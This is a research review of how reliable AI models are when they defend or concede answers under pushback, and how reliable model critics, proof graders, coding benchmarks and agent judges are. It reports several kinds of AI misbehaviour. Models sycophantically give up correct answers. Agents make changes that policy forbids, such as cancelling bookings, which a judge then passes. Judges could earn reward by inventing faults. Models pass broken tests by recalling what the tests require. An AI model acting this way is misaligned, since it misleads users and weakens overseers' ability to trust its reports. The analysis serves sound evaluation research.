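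Because of these biases, a model that gives up its answer after being told that a judge rejected it may be giving the judge's opinion too much weight. Its concession therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence against the answer. Asking the model to check its answer before showing it the verdict avoids this problem.

Asking a model how confident it is may not help much in judging whether its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that the confidence a model states in words mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. Token probabilities were a better guide to correctness.

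### Giving up correct answers under challenge

Many studies measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. That rate alone can't show whether the model is giving way or reconsidering, because a model that reconsiders should also abandon wrong answers. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured how often models abandoned correct answers and how often they abandoned wrong ones. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and were then told, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model could write a response before giving its final answer.

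The length of that response made a large difference. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its correct MMLU answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% but corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. As with revising rejected answers, a challenge helps only if the model's initial accuracy is below a break-even point. If the model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its correct ones, that point is c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, it was 76%, above the model's initial accuracy of 66%.

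A model can concede in its reply without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B, an open model from another family, opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" or an apology, yet it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. Counting these openings would greatly overestimate how often it changed its answer. Qwen3-4B sometimes gave up correct answers even when it was highly confident, abandoning 11.3% of those it had given with at least 90% confidence.

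Smaller models seem to do worse. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model, which switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong answers. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) extended the comparison to eight models and found that the two rates became about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also distinguishes switching to a wrong answer from giving up a correct answer without choosing another. Emotional pressure made Qwen-1.5B switch less often than a simple objection did, but the order reversed when answers given up without a replacement were also counted.

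Newer and much larger models still differ widely. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, they replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, then subtracted how often answers changed without it from how often they changed with it.

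On moral questions, models differed in which kind of pushback affected them more. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more to the mild dispute (22 points) than to the opposite view (13 points). Claude Opus 5 didn't change its verdicts in either case.

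The moral questions had no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six models an arithmetic task of tracking two counters through many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually improved under pressure. It was 51 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one when a user stated the opposite view, and 65 points more likely when the user mildly disputed its answer. Without an objection, it wrote out new calculations in only 15% of its replies. Under most of the objections, it did so in 70% to 91%, and about 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the correct answer.

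Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, was 16.5 points more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one when the user stated the opposite view. Most of the changes came in replies with no new working, and 98% of those replies changed the answer. In one case, Haiku had correctly traced 54 rounds, but after the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation and gave a wrong value.

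A detailed derivation can make a model defend an answer more firmly, whether or not the derivation is sound. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 conversations in which its earlier answer came with a full calculation, some with an error planted in one round. Under two kinds of dispute, the model was less likely to give up the wrong answer when it saw the flawed calculation than when it saw only the value and verdict. It still corrected the flawed calculations in 57% and 38% of replies, and abandoned the sound ones in only 6% and 4%. The experiment used only 21 sets of problems, and when the researchers tried new ones, it wasn't clear that a sound derivation made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer.

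Most of the commercial models did little or no reasoning before replying. Longer replies helped the small models correct themselves, so these results may understate how well the commercial models would do with more reasoning.

### The weight of a defence and of a concession

The formulas for an answer that the model disowns also apply here, but s is now the share of wrong answers that the model gives up, and t is the share of correct answers that it gives up. Giving up an answer multiplies the odds that it is wrong by s/t, and standing by it multiplies the odds that it is right by (1 − t)/(1 − s).

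The table applies this to the results above and to Gemma 3 27B's checks of its own trivia answers, which it made without being challenged. For Qwen and OLMo, s counts only wrong answers that the model replaced with the correct one, so the values in their last two columns are minimums.

| Model and test | Correct answers given up (t) | Wrong answers given up (s) | Concession: odds of being wrong multiplied by | Defence: odds of being right multiplied by |
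|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, short replies | 8.4% | 12.3% | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU, long replies | 19.7% | 33.7% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, long replies | 13.6% | 43.2% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic with full calculations | 6% | 57% | 9.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science (ARC-Challenge), long replies | 3.6% | 49.6% | 14 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia, no challenge | 2% | 32% | 16 | 1.4 |

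In every row, a model's defence of its answer is only weak evidence that the answer is correct, because these models keep many of their wrong answers as well as most of their correct ones. A defence could multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 10 only if the model gave up at least 90% of its wrong answers, and none of these models gives up nearly that many.

A concession can be much stronger evidence than a defence, but its strength depends heavily on the model. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, a concession raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 34% to about 62%, while a defence raises the chance that it is right from 66% to about 75%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the arithmetic task, a concession to a user who states the opposite view is slight evidence that the original answer was right.

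When a model is made firmer, its standing by an answer isn't necessarily better evidence that the answer is right. A model that almost never gives up an answer will stand by most of its wrong answers too, so its firmness provides almost no information. In a test where Qwen3-4B had to reply without reasoning, Lee altered the model's internal activity so that it never abandoned a correct answer, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

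If a model is 98% accurate, a concession that multiplies the odds of an error by 14 raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 2% to only 22%. That is still 11 times the model's average error rate, so the answer is worth checking.

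## How often is the judge, the critic or the answer key wrong?

When a model stands by an answer that an outside judge rejects, the judge may be wrong. How often this happens depends on the kind of judge and the information it has. Some model reviewers reject most of the correct code they read, while one judge of AI agents passed nearly everything, including actions that the rules forbade.

### Critics that report faults that aren't there

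In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in summaries of stories and articles. People who saw eight of its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. To check that the extra flaws were real, the researchers asked some writers to plant a subtle flaw in a summary and later judge the reviewers' criticisms. Reviewers caught the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers' criticisms.

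These figures don't show how often the critic itself was wrong, because the reviewers had already chosen which of its criticisms to use. The model had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect, so some of its criticisms were bound to be false.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to find bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. The critic caught more of these bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but reported far more trivial problems and nonexistent bugs than they did. The reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. Contractors who edited the critic's output caught about as many bugs as the critic alone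 and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

In one experiment, the critic reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic's objections were worth reading, although in about three-quarters of cases the reviewer wasn't persuaded that anything was seriously wrong. In some of the 24%, a false but convincing critique may have misled the reviewer.

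More recent models still often reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to decide, without running the programs, whether each one met its description. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a corrected program as well if the verdict was "no". The table shows the percentage results on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

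| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 3.6 |

Asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix raised its false rejections from 184 to 451. It had accepted only 19 buggy programs before, so the change added 267 false rejections to prevent at most 19 false acceptances. The explanation itself can't have caused the increase, because the prompts asked for the verdict first. Apparently, the request to justify the verdict or repair the code was enough to make the model more inclined to find fault.

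In 48% of the 4,190 false rejections that came with reasons, the stated reason was faulty logic in the program, often without an example of an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the reason was a requirement that the task did not contain. Jin and Chen suggest running both the original program and the model's proposed fix through tests. This is an easy way to expose a false alarm, but only if suitable tests exist.

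The rates may overstate the problem for current models. The newest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is over a year old, and none could reason at length before giving a verdict. MBPP also describes most tasks in a single sentence, so readers could reasonably disagree about what the program should do. On HumanEval, which has fuller descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict.

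### Graders of proofs

Models that grade proofs sometimes score them too high and sometimes too low. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Experts graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. Models then graded the same proofs, given a correct solution and a marking scheme. The table shows results for four models, using the most common of 16 grades from each.

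| Grader | Average bias, in points | Typical error, in points | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert compared with another | about 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.6 | 2.1 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.4 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.8 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.2 | 3.1 | 0.28 |

The typical error is the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight. Weighted kappa is

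κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ,

where Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gave i points and the other j, Eᵢⱼ is how often chance would produce that pair, and the weight wᵢⱼ grows with the square of the difference between i and j. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Three of the four models graded too generously, by up to two points out of seven. But the experts agreed with each other on the exact grade in only 58% of cases, and were within a point in 85%. A one-point difference between a model and an expert is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong.

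Whether a grader scores too high or too low can also depend on what it is given. In a separate test without extended reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B's grades were 1.5 points too high when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, and 3.4 points too low when it had neither.

All these proofs started from a reference solution, so the experiment doesn't test how graders treat a correct proof that uses an unusual method. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with experts on 840 solutions from 14 models. The grader's scores closely followed the experts' overall, but it was sometimes too harsh on unconventional correct proofs and sometimes missed high-level logical errors. If a model still judges its unusual proof correct after such a grader has rejected it, the proof deserves a closer look.

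Cheaper judges may also favour particular models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tried three such judges, including GPT-OSS-120B, and rejected them because they were either too inaccurate or biased towards some of the models they graded.

Judges do much better when the question is narrow. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test called BrokenArXiv, which asks models to prove statements that are known to be false. The judge only has to decide whether the response claims to have proved the statement or recognises that it is false, so it doesn't have to find the flaw in a proof. A judge and a person agreed on 95 of 100 responses, and a further review found that the person was wrong in three of the five conflicts.

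### Answers that contradict the key

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions that experts wrote, each with a reference answer. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) used a subset that other researchers had checked for errors. In its system, one model answers a question and another rewrites the answer as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change between states must rest on a citation, a calculation or a fact from the question. Model judges then check whether the stated reason covers the whole change. If every change passes, the system certifies the answer. Otherwise, it declines.

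Step-by-step judging is meant to expose hidden assumptions in an argument. In a test on 95 arguments with planted errors, the step-by-step judges caught 90, while the same model reading each argument as a whole caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the step-by-step judges caught 29 of 32 and the whole-argument judge caught 20.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Theoria certified 105 of 185 answers, of which 96 matched the key and nine contradicted it. To find out which side was wrong, Saldivar and Slivinski gave the nine conflicts to a panel of four AI systems, two based on GPT models and two on Claude. In the first round, the panel saw the two answers labelled only A and B. In the second, it saw which answer came from Theoria and which from the key. Each member could favour either answer or call the case ambiguous, and an answer needed three votes to win a round.

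| Question | Votes without labels (Theoria / key / ambiguous) | Votes with labels | Overall finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 1 / 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 / 2 | Ambiguous |
| 186 | 0 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 3 | Ambiguous |
| 205 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 0 | Ambiguous |
| 287 | 2 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 1 | Ambiguous |
| 328 | 0 / 3 / 1 | 0 / 4 / 0 | Key |
| 367 | 3 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 1 | Ambiguous |
| 392 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 0 | Theoria |
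| 460 | 0 / 0 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 4 | Ambiguous |
| 560 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 1 | Theoria |

The panel sided with Theoria in both rounds on two cases and with the key on one. Saldivar and Slivinski conclude that at most one of the nine is a clear error by their system, but the key may also be right in some of the six unresolved cases. If the panel's three decisions are correct, between one and seven of the 105 certified answers are wrong by this count, for an accuracy of 93% to 99%. Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favourable" accuracy of 100%, but that figure counts even the answer to question 328 as correct, though the panel rejected it twice.

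Telling the panel which answer was the key's made little difference to the vote totals. Theoria received 16 votes without labels and 15 with them, while the key's votes rose from seven to nine. On question 367, though, Theoria lost two of its three votes once the answers were labelled, so the panel may have deferred to the key in that case.

The panel's members were models, not experts, and they may share blind spots with Theoria, which also uses GPT and Claude models. The panel reviewed only conflicts, so if Theoria certified a wrong answer that matched a wrong key, the study counted it as correct.

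Theoria declined to certify 80 of the model's 185 answers. According to the key, 58 of those 80 (72.5%) were right, compared with 84% of all 185. A refusal therefore justifies some extra doubt, but it often means only that the system couldn't put the reasoning into the required form.

### Tests that reject working code

People have audited coding benchmarks more thoroughly. OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and its engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't, such as the function name `get_annotation`. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task came from a change that fixed three problems in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed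 that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The faulty tasks amount to about 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't audit. At the time, the best model was failing 19% of tasks. As models improve, faulty tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so when a strong model fails a test, that is a good reason to check the test.

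Passing such a test can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One involved the software Django, and its tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this in training, so its success was weak evidence that it could have worked out the solution from the task.

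OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

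Some of these tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best models pass 80.3% of all tasks, but the engineers judged only 65.9% to be sound, so the models must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 14% of the benchmark. This happens either because the tests are weak or because the models guess or remember what the tests require.

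### Judges of agents

An agent's work is harder to judge because what it did may differ from what it told the user. The benchmark tau2-bench tests agents on customer service for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database, for instance by cancelling a booking, but must follow a written policy. The official scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a reference. Companies usually have no such reference for real customers, so they may ask a model to read the conversation and decide whether the agent did its job.

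*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared verdicts from a GPT-4.1 mini judge with the official scoring on 2,160 episodes, each covering one customer's request. The judge agreed with the official scoring in only 56.2% of episodes, although it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode twice. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the official scoring failed, but failed only 17 that the official scoring passed.

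A third evaluator, a simple program, failed an episode if the task called for a database change and the agent made none, or if the agent made a change when none was called for. To determine which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague then labelled 120 episodes without seeing the reference or any of the verdicts. They settled their disagreements together.

In 11 of these episodes, the agent made a change that the policy forbade. In a typical case, it cancelled a booking against policy and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed all 11, while the official scoring and the simple program failed them all.

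The program's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Im counted an episode among the 11 only if the task called for no change and the agent made one, which is the same condition the program checks. The program also uses the official scoring's reference to determine whether a task called for a change, so its agreement with that scoring isn't independent evidence. The human labels are better evidence that the judge was wrong.

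They also make it possible to estimate how often the judge and the official scoring were each right when they conflicted. After weighting the sample to represent all the episodes, Im found that the official scoring matched the people's view of whether the agent had handled the task correctly 81.8% of the time, and the judge 58.4%. Exactly one of the two is right in each conflict, so the 23.4-point gap equals the share of episodes where only the official scoring is right minus the share where only the judge is. Conflicts make up 43.8% of episodes, so the official scoring is right and the judge wrong in about (43.8 + 23.4)/2 = 33.6% of episodes, and the opposite is true in 10.2%. This means the official scoring is right in roughly three-quarters of the conflicts.

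A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better, agreeing with the people 73.7% of the time and passing only six of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im also gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 changes, but it failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the people considered correct in every respect, compared with 11 of those episodes without the document. The document made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 mini, which still passed all 11 forbidden changes.

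A judge can also be wrong because it has less information than the agent. Im tested a model that checked each change before the agent could make it. In one case, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly for lack of confirmation that the order was still pending. The agent was right to keep trying, because the order record did confirm this. The software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status appeared at character 950.

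### A wrong verdict or an unclear task?

Some conflicts arise because the task allows two answers. The "ambiguous" cases in the Theoria study include some of these, but also cases where the panel split over which answer was right. All four panel members called question 460 ambiguous in both rounds, which suggests that its wording allows both answers. Nobody called question 205 ambiguous, but two members favoured each answer. If that question has a single answer, at least two members were wrong, so the split shows only that the panel couldn't settle it.

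It therefore helps to let reviewers say that both answers are defensible, and to count those votes separately from disagreements between reviewers. Looking beyond the task's wording also helps. OpenAI's investigating agents had access to the surrounding code because its conventions often settle what a vague description leaves open. If the conventions don't settle it, a failed test is weak evidence of the tested code's quality.

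This distinction can be hard to draw, even for people. In Im's study, the two people who judged whether the agent had complied with the policy agreed in only 65% of episodes at first, and in 74% after they settled on a common criterion and judged again. No automatic method in the main comparison matched their final labels more than 67.2% of the time, while calling every episode compliant would have matched 68.8%. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore come from ambiguity in the policy, which people also read in different ways. This ambiguity explains much less of the judge's record on the forbidden changes, because the two people had independently agreed on 10 of the 11.

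### Where outside verdicts are least reliable

A judge's error rates show how much each verdict should change the odds, as error rates do for a model's own concessions and defences. The table's figures for agents measure whether the agent handled the task correctly. They come from Im's 120 labelled episodes, weighted to represent all 2,160, and are rough, especially where a rate is close to zero.

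| Source of the verdict | Wrong work rejected | Correct work rejected | Rejection: odds of being wrong multiplied by | Pass: odds of being right multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval code, verdict only | 98% | 26% | 3.7 | 30 |
| GPT-4o on MBPP code, with explanation | 100% | 74% | 1.3 | Passed no buggy code |
| Theoria on Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
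| GPT-4.1 mini on agents | 8% | 3% | 2.4 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on agents, without policy | 70% | 23% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on agents, with policy | 100% | 74% | 1.4 | Passed no wrong work |
| Official scoring of agents | 84% | 20% | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Simple check for database changes | 50% | 3% | 15 | 1.9 |

The least reliable passes came from GPT-4.1 mini when it judged agents' conversations. About 57% of all the episodes were correct, and an episode that it passed had only a 58% chance of being correct. If it passes an episode in which the agent admits to breaking a rule, the pass gives almost no reason to doubt the admission.

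The least reliable rejections came from models that reviewed code without running it and had to explain their verdict. If 90% of the programs are correct, a rejection from GPT-4o under those conditions raises the chance of a bug from 10% to only 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rejections were almost as weak when it had the policy document. But both judges were so strict that a pass from either is strong evidence that the answer is correct.

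The simple check for database changes misses half of the wrong episodes, but its rejections are the most informative in the table. Although it can't determine whether a change was correct, when it rejects an episode because the agent changed something it should have left alone, anyone can confirm this from the database log.

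## Can a model be trained to report its own faults accurately?

To report a fault in its own work, a model has to detect the fault and then disclose it. Shao and colleagues' proof-writing model tended to call its own flawed proofs correct, so they designed DeepSeekMath-V2's training to give it a separate judge's skill at evaluating proofs and an incentive to use that skill on its own work.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

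They trained the judge first. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 means a fatal flaw and 1 a complete and rigorous proof. The judge learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof and end with a score. If the expert's score was s and the judge's was s′, the judge earned

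1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward does not depend on the judge's analysis. Suppose a proof fails because step 7 divides by a quantity that may be zero. A judge that scores the proof 0 because of an imaginary error in step 3 still gets the full reward. A judge can therefore earn a high reward by correctly guessing that a proof is bad and making up an error.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues introduced meta-verification, which checks whether the faults that a judge reports exist and justify its score. Mathematicians rated a set of the judge's analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict their ratings. They multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the judge could get no reward for a correct score if it had invented a fault.

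The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the judge's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the judge had just been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so some of the increase may come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly.

There is better evidence that the problem is real. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and marked where each invalid proof went fatally wrong. Eleven models judged the proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but the share it rejected for reasons that fitted the experts' analysis was only 55%. Across all the models, the average gap between these two rates was 12.3 percentage points. Another model compared the reasons with the experts' analysis,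 and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

When GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its reason was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time. An expert who checks only the fault the judge names might find nothing wrong there and clear an invalid proof.

A reported fault can also be real but too small to matter. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in this test, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. A meta-verifier therefore has to check both whether the fault exists and whether it justifies the score.

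Rewarding good reasons might also make the verdicts more accurate, but the evidence is thin. Kong and colleagues trained one version of an open model on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons. The version trained on both rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. The test used only 94 proofs, so the gain is a handful of proofs at most. Their meta-verifier also had an easier task than the one for DeepSeekMath-V2, because it had the expert's analysis of each proof.

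### Paying for an accurate self-score

Once the judge was ready, Shao and colleagues trained the proof-writing model to follow each proof with its own analysis and score. Let s now be the judge's score for the proof, s′ the model's score for its own proof, and m the quality rating of its self-analysis. As long as the response had the right format, the model earned

0.76 × s + 0.24 × m × (1 − |s′ − s|).

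The table shows the reward when the self-analysis gets full marks (m = 1).

| Judge's score for the proof | Model scores itself 0 | Model scores itself 0.5 | Model scores itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

In every row, the model gets the highest reward by giving the same score as the judge. A failed proof gets 0.24 if the model scores it 0, and nothing if the model scores it 1. A correct proof gets 1.00 if the model scores it 1, but only 0.88 if the model scores it 0.5. A model that finds a fatal flaw does best to repair it, since this can raise the reward from 0.24 to 1.00.

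Rewarding a model for admitting faults does not make deliberate failure its best strategy. If it writes a worthless proof on purpose and scores it 0, it receives a certain reward of 0.24. Suppose it instead makes a real attempt that has a chance q of being correct and is otherwise worthless, and still scores it 0. Its average reward is then 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q), or 0.24 + 0.52q. This is more than 0.24 whenever q is above 0, even if the model has no idea whether the attempt worked.

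A weakness of the formula is that it gives the model no reason to express its degree of confidence. If a proof has a 55% chance of getting a 1 from the judge and otherwise gets a 0, a self-score of 1 earns 0.132 on average, a self-score of 0.5 earns 0.12 and a self-score of 0 earns 0.108. The best self-score is therefore 1, just as it would be if the chance were 99%. An expert can't tell from the score alone which case applies, though the written analysis may help.

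The training has a more serious weakness when the judge is wrong. If the judge gives 1 to a flawed proof, the model earns 1.00 by agreeing and only 0.76 by scoring the proof 0, however well it explains the flaw. If the judge gives 0 to a correct proof, the model earns nothing by scoring it 1 and up to 0.24 by scoring it 0. The training therefore rewards the model for predicting the judge's score and penalises it for disagreeing when it is right.

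The model also starts each round of training from a copy of the judge, so the two probably share blind spots. Agreement between them therefore adds little evidence that a proof is correct. The model's self-assessment would be more useful alongside a judge that had no part in its training.

### Do the self-scores pick out better proofs?

Shao and colleagues tested the self-scores on 31 problems that countries had proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model ran 32 times on each problem. In each run, it wrote a proof, assessed it and tried to fix any faults it found, until it gave itself a perfect score or reached a limit of up to eight attempts. The proofs it scored highest were much better than the average proof, and the average improved as the limit rose.

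But the system's own judge graded these proofs, by majority vote over 32 analyses. Training had rewarded the model for predicting that judge's grades, so the result mainly confirms that the model learned to predict them. It's weaker evidence that the model can tell which of its proofs a mathematician would accept.

Mathematicians did grade the results of a larger search. For each problem, the model started with a pool of 64 candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times. It used the reported faults to write better versions, and repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. The mathematicians judged the model's solutions complete on 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, including 11 of the 12 on the 2024 Putnam, an exam for undergraduates in North America. The proofs for those 20 problems had passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues report that on the other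 problems, the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs.

This is much better evidence that a model can find good proofs by checking its own work. But it's weak evidence about how accurate individual self-assessments are, because the experts graded only the final proofs. Four unsolved problems are also too few to show how often the model admits that a proof has failed.

### Many checks by the same judge

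As the model improved, the judge needed new training examples that were hard enough to challenge it. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling as follows:

1. The judge writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
3. The system takes the lowest score that any analysis gave. If enough of the analyses with that score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
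4. If none of the analyses reports a fault that the meta-verifier confirms, the label is 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or leaves them to experts.

Repeated checks help because a single check may miss a subtle flaw. Suppose the checks are independent and each finds a particular flaw 10% of the time. Then 30 checks will find it at least once 96% of the time. But false alarms accumulate too. If each check has a 5% chance of reporting a nonexistent fault in a correct proof, 30 checks will produce at least one false report 79% of the time. Without meta-verification, the system would reject most correct proofs.

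In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels aligned well with expert judgements.

In practice, however, repeated checks by one model are far from independent. The final judge that Kong and colleagues trained rejected 77% of invalid proofs in a single check. When a proof had to pass all eight checks to be accepted, the judge still accepted 15% of invalid proofs, though independent checks would have let through almost none. The share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81% to 79%, whereas independent checks would have cut it to about 19%. The judge mostly repeated its verdict on each proof, whether right or wrong. A proof that passes many checks may therefore still contain a flaw that this model can't detect.

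### Training models to check their own solutions

Labels are easier to get when a problem has a numerical answer, because a program can compare the answer with a key. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such labels to compare two kinds of training on three small Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one version of each model for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions the second version judged were right and half were wrong, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

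The table shows the results in per cent. Solving accuracy is an average over six mathematics tests. Checking accuracy is for solutions that another model wrote.

| Model size (parameters) | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
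| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to check solutions did about as well at solving problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote less, and the largest used about a quarter as much text per problem. When Chen and colleagues had the largest model continue partial solutions containing planted mistakes, it recovered from the mistakes more often than the version trained to solve problems.

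Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not make a model correspondingly better at checking its own answers. Their results support this for the smallest model. But the largest model became 4.4 points better at checking another model's solutions after training on solving, and 5.0 points better after training on checking, so the difference may shrink or vanish in larger models. Kong and colleagues' results fit a weaker version of the claim. Across 11 much stronger models, skill at writing proofs correlated only weakly with overall skill at judging them (rank correlation 0.21), but strongly with the ability to reject invalid proofs (0.78).

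Better checking made the smallest model's self-assessments more useful. Chen and colleagues had it solve each problem 32 times and chose the most common answer, then tried also taking into account its verdicts on its own solutions. Using the verdicts lowered accuracy on two of four tests for the version trained to solve problems, from 15.8% to 13.6% on one. The version trained to check solutions improved on three tests and stayed the same on the fourth. Its largest gain, from 3.3% to 6.7%, was one more solved problem in a 30-problem competition.

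This kind of training has limits as a way to get a model to report its faults. The answer key covers only the final answer, so a model that accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer still earns the reward. The verdict also doesn't show where a fault is. Because half of the solutions in training were wrong, a model may learn to be too suspicious to be useful on problems it nearly always solves. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics.

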